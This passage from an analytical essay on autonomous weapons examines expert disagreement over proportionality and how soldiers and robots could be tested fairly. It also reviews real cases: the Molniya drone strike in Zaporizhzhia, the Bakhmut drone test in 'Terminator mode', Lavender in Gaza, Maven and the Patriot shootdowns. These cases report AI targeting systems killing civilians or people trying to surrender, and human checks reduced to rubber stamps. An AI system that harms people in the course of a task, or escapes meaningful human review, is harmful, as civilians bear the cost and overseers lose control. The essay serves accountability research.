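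The experts did understand the rule. Unlike the public, most of them avoided the two extreme answers, and individual academics and officers tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The academics' field and the officers' combat experience made little difference to the answers, but American academics and officers allowed more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. The order in which academics read the two cases also affected their answers, although it should have been irrelevant. The researchers found no such bias among the officers.

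Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor commenting on the results in the same 2019 publication, attributes part of the disagreement to different guesses about how much the attack would achieve. The scenario did not estimate how many soldiers the attack would save. Experts with better information might therefore agree more closely, and Kremnitzer recommends expressing military advantage as lives saved wherever possible. This is easier in the hostage case when the wounded soldiers are outside, because lives are at stake on both sides.

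Statman and colleagues find that experts agree only at the extremes, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the gain, so nobody can mark a machine's proportionality judgment right or wrong for the large range of attacks in between. A tester could fairly fail a robot that killed a hundred civilians to stop one fighter. If the robot accepted 60 civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters, the tester could say only that many experts would have allowed more and many others fewer.

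The other parts of the decision are less open to dispute. Shooting a man under a white flag is wrong on any of these views, and so is firing a missile when an armed entry would stop the same fighters and kill fewer hostages. Amichai Cohen, another commentator on the study, argues that proportionality protects civilians mainly through the duties around it: gathering intelligence, planning, giving warnings and investigating afterwards. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes him making a similar point. A tester can check whether a robot did these things without deciding how many deaths are too many.

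Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a rule against attacking in doubtful cases, much like Adil Haque's. They hesitate to endorse it because holding back may let an unjust enemy succeed or leave other civilians exposed, and they suggest that states might adopt it only when their survival is not at stake. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, is more pessimistic about how much practical guidance experts can give. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which is awkward to apply to a robot because it is concerned with the character of the person who decides.

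### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would require soldiers and robots to face the same scenes with the same information and options, which real wars don't provide. Armies investigate disasters and journalists retell narrow escapes, but almost nobody records the thousands of times a soldier looked at a civilian and correctly did nothing. The deaths in Shejaiya show that soldiers can fail badly, but without those records we can't tell how often they do.

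Researchers could build a house, hire actors as captors and hostages, and send in soldiers and robots with harmless ammunition. They would know who everyone was, so they could count each hostage shot, each surrender missed, and each captor who was spared and then killed someone. They could not reproduce the fear of death, which is central to Arkin's argument about why soldiers make mistakes, so soldiers would probably perform better in the exercise than in battle.

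The test would also have to be large. If soldiers wrongly shot someone in 2 per cent of runs and robots did so in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 runs with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The runs would have to cover many different situations, because robots with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If one robot mistook a mop for a rifle, every robot in the fleet might do the same, whereas one soldier's mistake would not carry over to other soldiers.

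The test should also include robots controlled by a pilot, and soldiers with software that warns them about civilians, as Lewis proposes. An autonomous robot could decide better than frightened infantrymen but worse than either of these.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of soldiers or commanders with machines in the same situations. WARBENCH scored language models against lawyers' checklists, and Drinkall compared models only with one another. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is closer because it had national security experts and language models play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. But the players advised on what a whole country should do and didn't have to make battlefield judgments such as distinguishing a captive from a guard.

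## Reports from weapons used in war

Armies are already using autonomous weapons without such a comparison. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the strike and reported on 24 August that the drone had no pilot and that its own software was choosing what to hit.

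### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its operators directed it to a petrol station and left the software to select the exact target during the last stretch of the flight. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

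Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone was on its way to a tank when it flew into the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering at ground level. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

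Forensic investigators, military officials and drone experts in Ukraine inspected what was left of this drone and of other Molniyas that had hit the city, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what they found. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of objects it was meant to attack.

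These findings support different parts of the claim. The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone by radio. (Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which need no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed the spool.) But a cruise missile has no pilot either, and it flies to coordinates that a person has entered. The computer isn't conclusive, because the drone could have used it only to navigate by comparing the ground with its stored images. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need to recognise propane tanks.

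Almost all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and accounts of the investigation differ on whether the readable module came from that drone or from others like it. No one outside the investigation has published the code. The conclusion is probably right, because the drones came from the same series of attacks and shared an unusual design, but it depends partly on inferring that the destroyed drone was like the intact ones.

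The drone had less autonomy than the robot in the hostage case, because people had already chosen the petrol station. It still counts as an autonomous weapon if its software decided which object to strike after it arrived.

### Whether the drone could have known about the people

The immediate cause of the deaths was bad flying. A drone that steered as badly could have hit the same wall even if it had excellent judgment about civilians, so the crash was not a failure of any of the four tasks the robot faces in the hostage case. But nothing published about the drone suggests that it attempted those tasks.

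The software reportedly had a list of things to attack. If it had no category for people, it could not have detected anyone at the petrol station, even a family standing beside a propane tank or people running for shelter. Nor could it have weighed their lives against the value of the tank. This is equivalent to setting the penalty for each dead hostage to zero in the earlier missile calculation.

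Nobody has published the full list, so people may have been on it. Systems of this kind learn categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person" from thousands of images, according to ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*. A drone can use the "person" category to target people as well as to avoid them, so the category would have protected people only if the drone also had a rule to break off its attack near them.

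Such a rule might have helped even after the drone had gone off course. With the building ahead and people below, it could have turned towards empty ground, if there was any within reach. But it could choose well only if its software represented the people on the ground. The onboard computer was powerful enough for object recognition, so if the software didn't represent them, that was probably the developers' decision and not a hardware limit. Legal judgment would be much harder to fit on that computer, given how badly small onboard models did in WARBENCH.

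If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed more people. The operators chose to attack that place. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. He is right that an object's appearance cannot make it a military objective, since a propane tank may heat homes or supply an army. His wording leaves out the choice of location, for which the operators might have had a military reason. No such reason is known, and even with a good one, they would still have had a duty to consider the people nearby.

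Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He worries that courts will struggle to find anyone who intended the deaths. Intent matters in a criminal trial, but proportionality depends on what an attacker should have expected. An explosion at a city petrol station endangers people whichever tank the software selects.

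### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used a less discriminating weapon two years earlier. In June 2026, New Scientist published Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy's account of a single test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Kokhanovskyy runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

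People chose a section of the front line and programmed ten quadcopters to fly to it. The flight covered three to five kilometres and took about ten minutes, according to dev.ua. The drones then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched the area and attacked whatever targets they found. "Everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead," he said, according to Glavnoe.in.ua. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

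If that description is accurate, people tried to separate soldiers from civilians by choosing a search area where they expected to find only the enemy, and the drones did not make that distinction themselves. A farmer who had stayed behind, or a volunteer driving in to evacuate him, would have become a target by being inside the unmarked boundary. Regional officials said in the spring of 2024 that several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar. Nobody has published the exact area the drones searched, so there is no way to know whether any of those people were at risk.

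Soldiers in the area who were out of the fight had no protection either. Russian soldiers have surrendered to ordinary Ukrainian drones, whose pilots saw them on video and guided them across the lines. If a soldier had raised his hands to one of these ten quadcopters, nobody would have been watching, and the drone, according to its maker, was set to kill him.

Better cameras would make a weapon ordered to attack everyone in an area more dangerous to civilians. Suppose 2 of the 50 people in the area are civilians. Drones that detect half of the people will find one civilian on average, and drones that detect everyone will find both. Better perception protects the hostages in most of the earlier examples, but drones with this order would try to kill all nine people in the house in the hostage case.

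Kokhanovskyy's account is also the only direct evidence for the test, which Kyiv has not confirmed. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but shells, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front. dev.ua reports several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. No published account explains what happened to all ten drones, or whether any of them attacked something it should not have.

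Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in people believing his drones work, though he said the test never led to wider use. Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Small Wars Journal reports that he wants those rules changed. His admission that the drones would kill anything they found is more credible than his account of their success, because it makes the weapon harder to justify.

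Ukraine has since resumed such experiments. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. According to Meduza, nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Many people see a human check as the remedy for weapons like these, and the best-known evidence on how such a check can work in practice comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli publications, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

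By their account, Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and searched for people with similar features. Those whose scores exceeded a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak. The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred early in the war and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and that the army then allowed units to rely on it widely.

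An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. This figure is rough, because the threshold changed during the war and the sample may not have been typical. It also depends on what counted as a correct identification. Some of Abraham's sources said that the program marked people who had only a loose connection to Hamas or who shared a name or nickname with a militant. A person could also meet the army's definition of a militant without being a lawful target, because being on an armed group's payroll or in its network is not the same as fighting for it.

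One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. This check could identify women wrongly selected as targets, but not a male teacher or rescue worker whose phone records resembled a militant's, so human approval would have done little to protect such a man.

According to the same sources, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army often attacked the men at home, where their families were. If it attacked 100 men listed as junior militants under a limit of 15, about 10 would be misidentified, but the rules would have allowed up to 1,500 civilian deaths. That figure is an upper limit, not a count of the dead. Even if Lavender's list had contained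 no wrong names, strikes under these rules could still have caused enormous civilian harm. The same limit would have permitted the missile in the hostage case.

The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that officers assessed proportionality separately for each strike and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israel Defense Forces told journalists it had not vetted the lists thoroughly, but that admission came from the unnamed officers, not the military. Outsiders cannot resolve the conflict. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, and the military has not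 released the review records that could test them.

On both accounts, Lavender put names on a list, an officer approved each strike, and a pilot or another crew carried it out, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It is better evidence about how people check a machine than about how a machine decides alone. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer whom Gault interviewed, says that people tend to trust automated systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are. This weakens the option of asking a commander in the hostage case, because asking helps the hostages only if the commander has time to look at the sensor data and is prepared to disagree.

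The death toll in Gaza can't show how much of the harm Lavender caused. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data suggesting that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. It attributes part of the toll to AI systems that sped up the attacks, and part to Israel's older methods of gathering intelligence and choosing targets. Israel used Lavender with high casualty limits and powerful bombs, and there is no equivalent campaign without Lavender to compare it with.

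A similar but smaller case occurred in 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a Syrian village. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Project Maven, a Pentagon program for recognising people and vehicles in video, detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that American observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi identifies the three men inside as farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died and the third, known as Barakat, lost an arm.

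The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not show why the men were there, so the commander had to judge that himself in the middle of a raid. Without the alert, the men might have driven past unnoticed. A detector can therefore increase civilian harm without making a mistake, if it alerts someone who is ready to shoot to more people. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review.

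### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Defensive systems that shoot at missiles and aircraft have also killed people by mistake, even though they are supposed to be the easy case for automation. The American Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies objects in the air, and it can fire automatically or after a crew approves. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

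On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, because they were based on weapons from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

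A Patriot radar then locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

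The crews' trust was understandable, because a real missile gives them very little time and they may die if they hesitate. But an operator under that pressure whose screen shows a missile has little basis for deciding that the object is an aircraft. The operator was not an independent check on the software, because both were using the same faulty information. An officer who sees only Lavender's list is in much the same position.

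The Patriot record is unusual because it includes a rough count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. The panel estimated that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two friendly aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,000 flights, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. Those two aircraft were also 18 per cent of the eleven objects that the batteries attacked in these figures. When innocent objects greatly outnumber enemy ones, a system that very rarely misjudges an innocent object can still make a large share of its attacks on them.

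Civilians outnumber fighters in most cities. Suppose a robot recognises every fighter, mistakes only one civilian in a thousand for a fighter, and patrols a district with a thousand civilians for each fighter. On average, half of the people it shot would be civilians. The house has far fewer civilians per fighter, so the robot's difficulty there is that people are close together and confused, not that there are so many civilians.

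### Machine error, careless use and deliberate attack

All these cases involve a machine, but the failure was not always in the machine. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a November report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed six places where the aid organisation works: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. In each, they asked whether the harm to civilians came from operational error, persistent weaknesses in how armed forces operate, or deliberate conduct.

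They found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these places. More than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones. They also found that AI programs generate targets faster than people can properly check them. Armed forces, they found, are carrying out more strikes, more quickly, with less scrutiny and against a wider range of targets.

Few of those deaths are evidence about autonomous weapons. In his foreword to the report, Jan Egeland, who heads the organisation, mentions at least one documented case in which a drone apparently selected a target without human oversight. Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025) estimates that there were 19,704 drone attacks in conflicts in 2024, up from 4,525 the year before. A person probably chose the target in nearly all of them. Many of these attacks therefore show what human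 operators do, and counting them against autonomous weapons would be a mistake.

Some of those operators attacked civilians on purpose. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots around the Ukrainian city of Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians, whom they could see on their screens. McAvoy and colleagues also find that many attacks are aimed at the civilian population itself. Better recognition software would not have saved those people. A machine programmed not to attack anyone it recognised as a civilian might have, but an army that wants to kill civilians has no reason to use one.

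Careless use is harder to identify because the people involved usually say that they followed their procedures. McAvoy and colleagues describe armed forces that define military objectives too broadly and use large explosives in populated areas. If the reports about Lavender are true, reviewing a name for 20 seconds is also careless. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot cut the time for checking targets and then use lack of time as an excuse. That seems right when the force chooses to hurry, but it applies less well to the Patriot crews, who would have had to decide before an incoming missile arrived.

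The Zaporizhzhia strike had at least two of these causes. The drone made a navigation error, and people had sent it to a petrol station in a city, apparently with software that had no way to protect bystanders. If better steering would only have moved the explosion from the people beside the building to the people at the pumps, most of the blame lies with the decision to send the drone. That decision may have been careless or a deliberate attack on a civilian site, depending on what the operators knew about the station. Russia has not explained the decision.

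Even when an error is known, a machine's part in it may be unclear. UK Defence Journal quotes a report on the strikes on Iran that attributes an attack on a school in Minab to human error. The attack reportedly killed more than 150 people, mainly children. The same report suggests that digital systems made the speed and scale of the campaign possible, and says the Pentagon was cutting its civilian protection offices at the time. Software, haste and the loss of experienced staff could each have contributed, and determining which did would require the records of that particular decision.

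### What battlefield reports leave out

The Zaporizhzhia strike, in which a drone of this kind killed three civilians, proves that such a weapon can kill civilians, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing the drones there since May and launching them in waves, but no public source gives the number of flights or lists what each drone hit. Nobody reports the occasions when a machine correctly held its fire, either. If Russia had sent 20 of these drones before one killed the three civilians, that would be a very bad record, but if it had sent 2,000 and the others had all hit military equipment, the same deaths might compare well with the record of piloted drones.

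The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Journalists look for the first death of its kind, companies describe tests that went well, and armies prefer to announce successes. Investigators learned about the Molniya's software partly because some drones failed to explode. If a later version destroys itself more reliably, investigators will learn less about it, even if it kills more people.

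The warring parties hold most of the evidence. Ukraine has the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, Israel has the Lavender records, and the account of the Bakhmut test comes from the man who made the drones. The number of American strikes that Project Maven assisted is secret. Shabibi tried to get around this secrecy by studying Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. This finding is useful for checking claims that the software protects civilians, but it is weaker evidence that Maven caused harm, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since scrapped a database of civilian harm records, which will make such studies harder.

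A pilot's video feed can show investigators what the pilot saw, but a drone without a link sends nothing back, and the explosion may destroy whatever it stored, so sometimes no one has the evidence. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Arkin hoped that robots would deter crimes by recording the conduct of the soldiers beside them. That could work for a robot that returns from its mission, but not for a drone that destroys itself in the attack.

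The missing record matters most in a case like the house. Suppose a jammed drone attacked it and rescuers later found nine bodies. They might identify the four hostages, and perhaps the weapon that killed them. But they could not tell whether the drone had failed to detect the hostages, misclassified them as fighters, or classified them correctly and attacked anyway, and each of those failures would need a different fix. They also could not tell whether one of the fighters had raised his hands.
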